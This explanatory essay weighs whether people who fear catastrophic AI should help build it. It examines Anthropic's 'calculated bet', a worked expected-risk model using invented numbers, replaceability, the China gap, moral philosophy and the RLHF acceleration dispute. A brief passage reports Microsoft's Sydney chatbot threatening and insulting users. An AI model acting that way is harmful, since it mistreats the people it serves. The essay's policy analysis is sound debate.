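# Should people who fear advanced AI help to build it? The hedging argument and its critics

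## What the hedging argument claims

Some people build advanced artificial intelligence, fund it or work for the companies that do, even though they think it could end in a catastrophe such as human extinction or the permanent loss of control to AI systems. They usually argue that this kind of AI is coming anyway and will go better if careful people take part. This reasoning is the hedging argument, the claim that partial support for AI development lowers the expected harm from an AI one fears. (Expected harm is how bad an outcome would be, multiplied by how likely it is.) Critics reply that taking part brings the danger closer and weakens the alternatives.

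The argument is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Much of the discussion is about Anthropic because its leaders give the hedging argument as a reason for the company's existence. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says the founders started the company because they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, and they were not confident that this would go well.

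Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how its AI model Claude should behave, states the argument in one sentence. It calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The bet depends on that condition, and the sentence gives no other reason to build AI.

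Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a longer version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A company that did all this well and led others to do the same could therefore "reduce the overall risk from AI", compared with a world in which nobody had founded it. That is the right comparison, and most of the dispute is over whether such a company would in fact lower the risk.

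### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises.

1. Somebody will probably build dangerous AI.
2. One person's or one company's abstention will not prevent it.
3. Careful participants lower the chance of catastrophe.
4. The gain from their care exceeds the harm of any acceleration they cause, where acceleration is the time by which their support brings dangerous AI closer, counted in months.

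Some critics reject the first premise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation changes where that is. If he is right, anyone who assumes that dangerous AI will arrive regardless has ruled out the most useful work, which is trying to prevent it.

The second premise is about replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one developer abstained. It is a separate claim from the first, though the two are easy to confuse. Dangerous AI could be very likely overall and still depend heavily on a handful of companies, in which case one of them dropping out would matter. The reasoning is also somewhat circular when several developers each cite the others as the reason abstention is pointless.

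The third premise requires a careful developer, meaning a frontier developer that takes more precautions than its rivals. Whether any given company qualifies is in dispute. If one exists, it might help by being the first to build the dangerous system. It might use its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, for testing that a company with close rivals would skip. It might also induce rivals to copy safer practices by showing that these are compatible with commercial success, an effect Anthropic calls the race to the top.

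The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the best practice in the industry is good enough. If it is still badly inadequate, he argues, bringing every developer up to it achieves too little to justify joining a race to superintelligence. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi doubts this too, because he finds no explanation of why the company would notice in time and then act. Amodei's remark also doesn't specify what evidence would trigger a stop, as a full pause commitment (a developer's promise to stop training or release under stated conditions) would.

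Supporters concede the most on the fourth premise. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the leading position, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and he calls this a real tension. The tension grew during 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay before the one cited above, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. This is called recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means AI systems designing and building their own successors without human involvement. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up. He still wants Anthropic to build AI, and says the company has always aimed for a "middle way" between building too fast, which is reckless, and not building,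 which gives up the benefits of AI or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

A reader could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because only the fourth compares the benefits of support with its harms.

In June 2026, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, likened this reasoning to sending a vanguard into a forest of monsters. The image helps sort out who disagrees with whom. If everyone will enter the forest regardless, it makes sense for the most careful people to go first. If nobody has to enter, or if the crowd follows only because it sees the vanguard set off, sending the vanguard is the mistake. A vanguard that wakes the monsters earlier has also done harm, even if it fights better than anyone else would have.

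### Why "hedge" is an awkward word

In finance, a hedge is a second position that pays out when the first one loses. An airline loses money when fuel becomes expensive, so it buys contracts that gain value when the price rises. If the price jumps, the contracts cover part of the loss. If it drops, the airline loses some money on the contracts but saves on fuel. The hedge works because buying the contracts does not noticeably raise the price of fuel.

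Support for AI development lacks that property. The money and talent that make a careful developer strong enough to matter also help to bring about dangerous AI sooner. Supporters would need to know how much their help adds to the risk before they could count it as protection.

The word "hedge" also fits badly because the airline's contracts reduce the loss from a price rise without changing its likelihood, while a careful developer is supposed to make catastrophe less likely. The developer's value lies entirely in that prevention, since it can't compensate anyone after human extinction. Anthropic's own word for this is a bet. "Hedge" does describe the attitude fairly well, since these people would rather the technology were not coming so fast and keep a stake in it in case nobody can stop it.

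### Four kinds of support, and whose safety each protects

"Support" covers several quite different acts, and the case for one of them may be no case at all for another.

The largest commitment is to found a frontier AI developer, where the safety at stake is the whole world's. The founders may become extremely rich, but their wealth is not part of the argument. If anything, it is a reason to check their estimates.

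Working for a frontier developer is also a way to try to make the world safer, on a smaller scale. An engineer joins a company that already exists, so her effect on it is the difference between her and whoever would otherwise have had the job. Replaceability therefore matters more to her than to anyone else.

People may invest in AI to protect the world or only themselves. An investor may believe that her capital helps a careful company stay near the front, or she may plan to spend the profits on safety work. The second plan is a form of mission hedging, which means investing in assets that pay most when the problem one wants to fight gets worse, so that the money arrives when it is most needed. An investor who just fears that AI will take her job may instead buy shares so that she owns something if her wages fall. That is a hedge in exactly the airline's sense, because it protects her without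 making anyone else safer.

The last kind of support is helping an AI for fear that it will otherwise retaliate. This idea is best known from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Such help protects only the supporter, if it protects anyone, and it may well harm the rest of the world by helping to create the AI she fears.

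### A test with invented numbers

For support that aims at the world's safety, a short calculation shows what the disagreement is about. It uses six quantities to compare the risk of catastrophe with and without the support. The six values below are invented, not estimated, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and the two sides of the comparison close together.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
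|---|---|---|
| w | Chance that somebody builds the dangerous AI without the support | 1 |
| r | Risk of catastrophe if an ordinary developer builds it | 20% |
| c | Risk of catastrophe if the careful developer builds it | 14% |
| q | Chance that the careful developer builds it first | 0.25 |
| h | Risk added by each month of acceleration | 0.3 percentage points |
| m | Months of acceleration that the support causes | 6 |

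Without support, there is no careful developer in the race, and the risk is the chance that somebody builds the AI times the risk when an ordinary developer does it:

w × r

With support, the test treats building as certain. The careful developer gets there first in some cases and an ordinary one in the rest, and everyone bears the cost of having had less time to prepare:

q × c + (1 − q) × r + h × m

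On the invented numbers, the risk without support is 1 × 20%, or 20%. With support, the cases in which the careful developer wins contribute 0.25 × 14%, or 3.5 points, and the cases in which it loses contribute 0.75 × 20%, or 15 points. Six months of acceleration at 0.3 points a month add another 1.8 points. The total is 20.3%, so support raises the risk slightly, even though the developer is careful and has a one-in-four chance of winning.

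Rearranging the two expressions shows what has to be true for support to lower the risk:

q × (r − c) > h × m + (1 − w) × r

The left side is the benefit in the third premise, which here is 0.25 × 6 points, or 1.5 points. The first term on the right is the harm from acceleration. The second is the harm if the first two premises are wrong and the AI might never have existed without the support. Here w is 1, the value most favorable to the hedging argument, so the second term is zero. Dividing the 1.5-point benefit by 0.3 points a month gives a break-even of five months. Support helps if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than that and hurts if by more.

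The same figures can guide smaller decisions. Each percentage point added to the careful developer's chance of winning lowers the risk by 0.06 points, which offsets the risk added by about six days of acceleration. A single engineer will not add a whole percentage point, but she can still ask whether her work would raise the careful developer's chance by enough to offset the acceleration it causes.

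### Where the test is too simple

The formula treats the six quantities as independent, but they aren't. Amodei's remark about being ahead ties q directly to m. If the careful developer doubles its chance of winning to 0.5, but the harder race also doubles the acceleration to twelve months, risk with support rises to 20.6% and the world is worse off than before.

The rivals' risk r will also change. If the race to the top works, ordinary developers become safer, and in the base example a 0.4-point fall in r is enough to cancel the entire disadvantage of support. But as thezvi points out, a company that races in order to lead by example induces others both to improve their practices and to race. Rivals in a hurry may cut corners, which raises r, and the careful developer may cut some of the same corners, which raises c towards r. Halving the gap between r and c also halves the break-even.

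It is also wrong to treat h as constant. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) by studying them. He thinks that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His argument for slowing down therefore implies that a month of acceleration, including any his own company causes, does more harm now than it did in 2023. At the invented rate of 0.3 points a month, a year's delay would cut a 20% risk by 3.6 points, to 16.4%. Anyone who takes "greatly" to mean more than this should use a larger h. At 0.5 points a month, the break-even falls from five months to three.

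The test also assumes a supporter big enough to decide whether a careful developer exists. For an employee or a small investor, the company exists either way, so what matters is how much she changes q and m. If w were below 1, it would be absurd to treat building as certain once she joins, because one more employee does not make a likely event certain.

The test counts only catastrophe, while Amodei also gives weight to curing diseases and to keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Someone who shares those aims could consistently accept a 20.3% risk over a 20% one, but they would then be defending AI development for those benefits and no longer claiming that support reduces the danger. The test also compares support only with staying out, though a person who stays out might spend their effort on slowing everyone down.

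Above all, nobody has measured these quantities, though there are informed judgements about some of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if humanity built AI as fast and as easily as it could, according to the introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). That is far above the invented 20%, but a higher r does not settle the matter for either side. If r, c and h are all two and a half times as large, r is 50% and the break-even is still five months. The answer depends on how much safer the careful developer is, how likely it is to win and how much harm each lost month does. The people best placed to judge the first two work for the developers, and Karpf notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing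 to sell shares to the public.

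## Would it be built without you?

The base example set w, the chance that somebody builds the dangerous AI without the support, at 1. Few people would defend exactly that number, though supporters often write as if w were close to it. An estimate has to specify whose support is missing, who would carry on without them, and by when the AI would be built. The claim that somebody will build it "eventually" is almost impossible to refute, so it helps to pick a period, such as the next twenty years.

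Suppose three other developers would carry on, each with an even chance of success. If those chances were independent, all three would fail one time in eight, so w would be about 0.88. A fourth would raise it to about 0.94, and a dozen would make it practically 1. But the chances are not independent, because the developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and use similar methods, and one law could bind several of them. If there is a 10% chance that some shared obstacle stops them all, w cannot exceed 0.9, however many developers there are.

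But a shared obstacle would usually stop the supported company too, so the test is wrong to treat building as certain once the support is there. If a treaty has a 10% chance of stopping everyone, with or without the support, both risks shrink by a tenth, to 18% without support and about 18.3% with it, and the verdict stays the same. So a person can think AI is far from inevitable and still accept the hedging argument. A low w weakens the argument only when the support itself affects whether AI gets built, for example because the supported company has an idea that nobody else would have had, or persuades legislators that they can safely leave the matter to industry.

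### One engineer and a whole company

When an engineer turns down a job at a frontier developer, the company hires the next candidate after a short delay. That candidate leaves a vacancy elsewhere, which a third person fills, and so on. The industry as a whole loses perhaps a fraction of one worker, so w is practically 1 for nearly every engineer.

OpenAI's founders thought the best researchers were hard to replace. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails from the time, which were made public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote that the field still lacked key ideas, that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", and that massive computing clusters mattered less. A few days later Elon Musk, another co-founder, wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped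 by Deepmind". Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, which suggests that it also thought such people were hard to replace.

Chips may now matter more than people. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and argues that China's constraint is the supply of advanced chips and memory. If that is right, one more ordinary engineer matters even less than in 2016, though the rare person with the missing idea is still an exception.

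If an AI company closed, the field would lose far more than it does when an engineer leaves, but less than the company's size suggests, because its researchers could move to rivals and other developers would buy its chips. Founders are harder to replace than engineers, since most engineering jobs attract plenty of good candidates but few people are ready to start the same company with the same backers.

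### Built anyway, or built as soon

Supporters often argue that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, then write as if they had shown that somebody will build it just as soon. The first claim is about w, while the second is about m, the months of acceleration, and is much harder to establish. If a company's absence would delay dangerous AI by four months, somebody still builds it and w is still 1, but the company's presence has left the world four fewer months to prepare.

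Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. Just after that, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which started one anyway. The episode supports the view that one company's restraint does not prevent much. It is weak evidence, because the account comes from Anthropic's own chief executive and the company delayed only a product release while research continued. It also does not show whether the race would have begun at the same time if Anthropic had never existed.

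### Why the founders founded

DeepMind came first, in 2010, and it fits the hedging argument least well, because its founders had no careless leader to overtake. They said they aimed to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. They knew about the danger. Shane Legg, one of the three founders, told the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Google bought the company in 2014.

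OpenAI's founders had Google in mind as a rival. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI that would hire many of the top fifty or so researchers and put the technology in the hands of a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation".

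Altman's email states almost the whole hedging argument in two sentences, but he moves from "nobody can stop humanity" to "we should do it first" without considering whether a second project would make Google hurry. His plan to hire many of the top fifty is also hard to reconcile with the premise that abstaining is useless. If fifty people mattered that much, it would have been worth asking what would happen if many of them declined to build it for anyone.

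Musk was at least as worried about who would control AI as about accidents. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, and he also feared that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create a dictatorship. He judged the competition poorly. In a later email that Fortune (2024) quotes, he called his car company, Tesla, the only path that could hope to "hold a candle to Google", and said that even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small but not zero. OpenAI became one of the leading developers without Tesla.

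Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei writes that he came to AI from biology in 2014, hoping to speed up medical research, and that the risks soon raised the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered that how developers build AI matters a great deal in a world where "a sizable number of actors" can do so. That condition fits 2026 better than 2021, when far fewer companies were training models near the frontier.

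Musk incorporated his own company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In July he said publicly that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic and he would rather take part than watch. A quarrel with OpenAI also lay behind the new company. OpenAI said, while Musk was suing it, that he had left after failing to get majority equity and full control. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, feared Musk much as he feared Hassabis. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which they told him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over the finished AI.

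### Did fear of AI create the competition?

Fear of Google helped to produce OpenAI. People who had lost faith in OpenAI then founded Anthropic and xAI, and in 2024 Sutskever left to co-found another developer, Safe Superintelligence. Each new company was one more rival that the next founder could cite as a reason to build. Some people in the AI safety movement conclude that their circle played a substantial part in creating the leading companies, and suspect that the world would be better off if none of those companies existed.

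The obvious reply is that there was a great deal of money to be made. Developers found that models improved fairly reliably with more data and computing power, and once this was clear, any company with enough capital had a reason to try. OpenAI's emails support this reply quite well. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce a billion dollars of funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. People at Facebook could compete without fearing extinction. The company was making million-dollar offers to researchers while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears "hysterical".

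However, the emails also show that OpenAI intensified the competition. On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day, and within months Musk was asking for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result in six to nine months. A new competitor changes what the existing ones do, which is one reason to distrust confident claims about what would have happened without it.

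My reading of this record would be too neat if it gave fear the credit for the whole industry.

Fear of AI probably added several strong companies and brought some of the competition forward, though Google and Facebook would very likely have built large models without it. None of this lowers w for an engineer deciding in 2026, because she faces the field as it is now. It should make her warier of the argument as a general policy, because the people who acted on it kept adding competitors, which made its premise more likely to be true for the next person.

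### Who could build it now

The number of developers near the frontier depends on where one draws the line. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts two that dominate progress, Anthropic and OpenAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China.

The leading American AI companies have models of very similar capability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but since it lost the top spot in February 2024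 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In November 2026 OpenAI's newest Astra model was level on the index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as thezvi reports in *AI #195*, so if either company disappeared, the other would already have a model of equal capability. This is the best evidence for the hedging argument's claim that dangerous AI will not be prevented if just one company abstains.

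Chinese developers are further back. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months. In April 2026, the American standards institute NIST put one DeepSeek model about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, thinks the lag may reach nine months.

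By contrast, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models just 3% behind on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% figure rests on a single ranking, in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. This figure and the lag in months may both be right, because a few points near the top of a test can take many months to gain. The lag in months is more useful for estimating w.

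If every frontier developer shut down, anyone with enough chips could still start from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model once it is on thousands of hard drives, and the best ones are less than a year behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* presents evidence that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

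### What the gaps leave out

All these lags describe followers who have a leader to learn from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They argue that one should therefore ask how large the gap would be if the Americans slowed down. Even if China is seven months behind now, it could take much longer than that to catch up after an American halt, because it would have no new American models to learn from.

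Amodei has treated the Chinese threat as decisive. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", and he still calls a halt infeasible. Qian thinks that Americans exaggerate the danger. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot replace missing chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough, so people can always answer calls to slow down with "get ahead first".

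China may also not want to build the dangerous system. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, put America's advantage in computing power at tenfold, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. It described Chinese leaders who do not really believe in superintelligence and whose strategy is to follow closely and win on applications such as robots and drones. If this is right, w without the American companies could be well below 1 for some years. That is quite uncertain, since leaders can change their minds, and a successful American system would give them good reason to.

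Karpf objects that profit and regulation decide which technologies develop. This does little to rebut the claim that AI development would continue if one company left a crowded field, but it is a much stronger objection to the claim that nothing could stop all the companies.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Arms dealers have long used this defence. A minister approves the sale of fighter jets to a dictatorship and explains that another country would otherwise sell them. Sometimes this is false, or only partly true because the other country would deliver later or sell worse jets. The harder question is whether the claim excuses the sale when it is true.

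In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the work along faster. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. Someone who agrees can refuse to build AI even if w is 1, because their objection doesn't depend on any estimate of expected harm. George's case is also easier than a frontier developer's, since he can help by working slowly, while a developer has to keep up.

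Jonathan Glover examined the consequences themselves in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each clearly harms one villager. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total.

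An engineer's effect on AI, like the bandit's theft of a single bean, is small but still counts. At the invented rate of 0.3 percentage points a month, bringing dangerous AI forward by one hour adds about 0.0004 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe killed eight billion people, that would be roughly 33,000 expected deaths. Her small good effects count in the same way. If her safety work raised the careful developer's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point, that would more than offset the hour.

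Glover's bean example does not settle the arms dealer's case, because each bandit takes some beans, whereas a perfectly replaceable seller adds nothing to the total. Derek Parfit addressed that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each shooter can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. The relevant acts are those of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

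The figures on gaps help to estimate the size of that group for AI. Suppose that three companies would each leave w at 1 by dropping out alone, but would lower it to 0.5 by dropping out together. Each can truthfully say that dropping out alone would leave the risk at 20%, although together they could halve it. If the group also has to include dozens of Chinese developers and everyone with a copy of an open-weight model, it is much harder to get everyone to drop out together, which makes the excuse better.

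Joint abstention also depends on what the parties want. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a two-player race. In one version, both players would rather pause, but each fears being the only one to do so. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Reassurance could solve the problem in the first case, but it would do little to stop a determined laggard, who in the model stops sprinting only after coming to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought.

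Many people inside the industry seem to think reassurance would help. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. That is a good question because Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. If he would reject even a universal pause, then "someone else will" is not his real reason for building, and his argument must rest on the benefits of AI.

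### The example with w at 0.9

Now suppose support does affect whether anyone builds the AI, and set w at 0.9. The risk without support falls from 20% to 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. The risk with support is still 20.3%, so the disadvantage of support grows from 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

The extra two points outweigh the whole benefit of the careful developer, which was 1.5 points. Support would therefore raise the risk even if it caused no acceleration at all. The other invented values being equal, the break-even moves as follows:

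| w | Risk without support | Acceleration at which support breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 months |
| 0.98 | 19.6% | 3.7 months |
| 0.95 | 19% | 1.7 months |
| 0.925 | 18.5% | 0 months |
| 0.9 | 18% | None: support always raises the risk |

At w = 0.9 and six months of acceleration, the careful developer would need a 63% chance of building the AI first, instead of 25%, for support to break even.

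The result is so sensitive because a world without the dangerous AI avoids all 20 points of risk, while the careful developer winning removes only six. An engineer can mostly ignore this, since her joining hardly changes whether anyone builds the AI. An American company that is level with its nearest rival can reasonably argue that its w is above 0.925. Altman had much weaker grounds for that claim in 2015, when the only rival he named was Google.

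## How much does support speed up the race?

With w set back to 1, the answer in the invented example depends on whether acceleration stays below the five-month break-even. No study has measured how many months any company has sped up the race. There are only a few guesses, some from people who have worked for the developers in question.

The simplest way to estimate m, the months of acceleration, is to start from a percentage. Suppose dangerous AI is T months away without the support, and the support makes the whole field progress faster by a fraction g from now on. The same work then takes T / (1 + g) months, so:

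m = T − T / (1 + g)

If T is 60 months and g is 5%, the work takes 57.1 months, so m is 2.9 months. To reach the five-month break-even, support would have to make the whole field about 9% faster for five years. No single engineer could do that, but one of the leading companies might.

Estimating g is the hard part, because support can speed up the field in several ways. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, names three from his time at Anthropic: pushing the frontier, helping Chinese developers through distillation, and putting pressure on rivals. Support can also draw new money and people into AI, and safety research can make AI products more useful and so more profitable.

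### Pushing the frontier and being copied

A company that trains the world's most capable model brings that level of capability forward only by the extra time its nearest rival would have needed to reach it. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is seven weeks, so the direct effect of any one leader is probably closer to two months than to a year.

This assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader, which is wrong in two ways. Without the leader, the rival could have hired the leader's researchers and bought its chips, which would have shortened the delay. But the rival would have had one fewer company to learn from and keep up with, which would have lengthened the delay.

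Rivals learn from published papers, staff who change jobs, products that show what is possible, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a forum essay, rates the leakage of Anthropic's research as "plausibly low-ish". According to the essay, Anthropic seems to have revealed little about reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, until OpenAI and DeepSeek had already exposed the method. Keeping methods secret does not prevent distillation, though, since anyone with access to a model can record its answers.

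Copying affects m only if it changes when the first dangerous system arrives. A developer that always stays seven months behind will never be first, even if it copies everything. But it inherits the leader's progress, so if the leader reaches a capability three months early, the follower probably will too. Copying also shrinks the lead that a careful developer hoped to use for testing, and a close follower gives the leader a reason to hurry.

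### Pressure on rivals

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the company has little effect on how fast other AI companies move. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2025, he expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down" if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies. The remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent, and progress would slow mainly because fewer people were working on it. If only Anthropic dropped out, he says, its rivals would be delighted because they would have a better chance of winning.

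Karnofsky knows the industry well, but he is not neutral. His wife co-founded Anthropic, which, according to the episode's introduction, gives him a big financial stake in the company's success. He does say he would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal, so he is not dismissing the downside of acceleration.

His argument is good evidence that the rivals would not stop if Anthropic did, but they might still slow down. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* points out that even a company that cares nothing about extinction has reason to delay a release, to avoid launching a broken or insecure product. The company will cut that delay short if a competitor might get there first. The essay concludes that Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little", though not by much, mostly by putting pressure on OpenAI as one of its two or three real competitors.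 It adds that the founding of Anthropic, and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, probably shortened timelines significantly.

The essay's greater concern is who else joins the race. When a company announces that it is trying to automate AI research to gain a lasting advantage, other companies and governments may decide they need to do the same. That could make the race more hostile even if it ended no sooner.

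Counting early product releases as early dangerous AI can overstate m. If pressure makes OpenAI release a finished model three months sooner, the research behind its next model may hardly speed up. The early release matters more if it brings in revenue or investors who pay for larger training runs. So releasing a product three months early could add a few days to m or most of the three months, depending on how much it increases spending on training.

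### New money, and the dispute over human feedback

Investment in a careful developer speeds up the field only if the money would otherwise have gone outside AI. If someone invests $1 billion and would otherwise have put $800 million of it into other AI companies, the field has gained $200 million. Likewise, a physicist who moves into AI adds to the field's talent, while a researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic mostly changes where the work happens.

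The most detailed public attempt to estimate how much time a given amount of money takes off the race came out of a 2023 dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts will score well. Researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models partly as safety research, because it is a way to get a model to do what people want. OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped to build the product that set off the race.

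In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. His main argument was that researchers cannot make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until somebody has built the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same methods. He also thought that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because developers could get similar results by training models to imitate good answers, and that others would develop it anyway if it did become profitable.

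In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these wild guesses, but the two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver, Christiano's chief critic in the comments, thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and owed most of its success to RLHF. He estimated total investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so ChatGPT would have raised it by 2% to 5%. If progress were proportional to spending, that increase over one year would speed up AI by about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed that a single year's increase would speed it up by less than a week, and that the total effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks.

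Oliver's own guess was an acceleration of 8 to 16 weeks. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he explains that he thought this money would go more directly into general AI than most AI investment does, which might make it three to five times as harmful. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had drastically changed the competition between Google and Microsoft. After reading about ChatGPT's 100 million users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. If that increase applies to the whole range, the range becomes 12 to 24 weeks, and its upper end is just past the five-month break-even.

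The two men disagreed more about the cause of the effect than about its size. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success to its free and simple chat interface, and to how badly people had underestimated language models. He thought GPT-4, which came out a few months later, would have corrected that underestimate anyway. He also cited comparisons showing a real but modest difference between two similar OpenAI models, only one of which had been trained with RLHF.

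Oliver's best evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, Sydney, that threatened and insulted some of its users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Oliver concluded that the next best method after RLHF produced a commercially useless product. Other commenters replied that Microsoft might have trained Sydney badly, since earlier models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as it did. This single case rests on guesses about a secret training process, so it is weak evidence.

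Another commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* objected that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. He is right that the objection leaves out timing, but his own defence leaves it out too. If RLHF came a year early, so did both the safety lessons and the profitable products, and he has to count both.

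He also conceded that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work well on models of GPT-3's generation, and that the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he had expected. He called this the best argument against the work's value, because safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He thought the bigger case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all.

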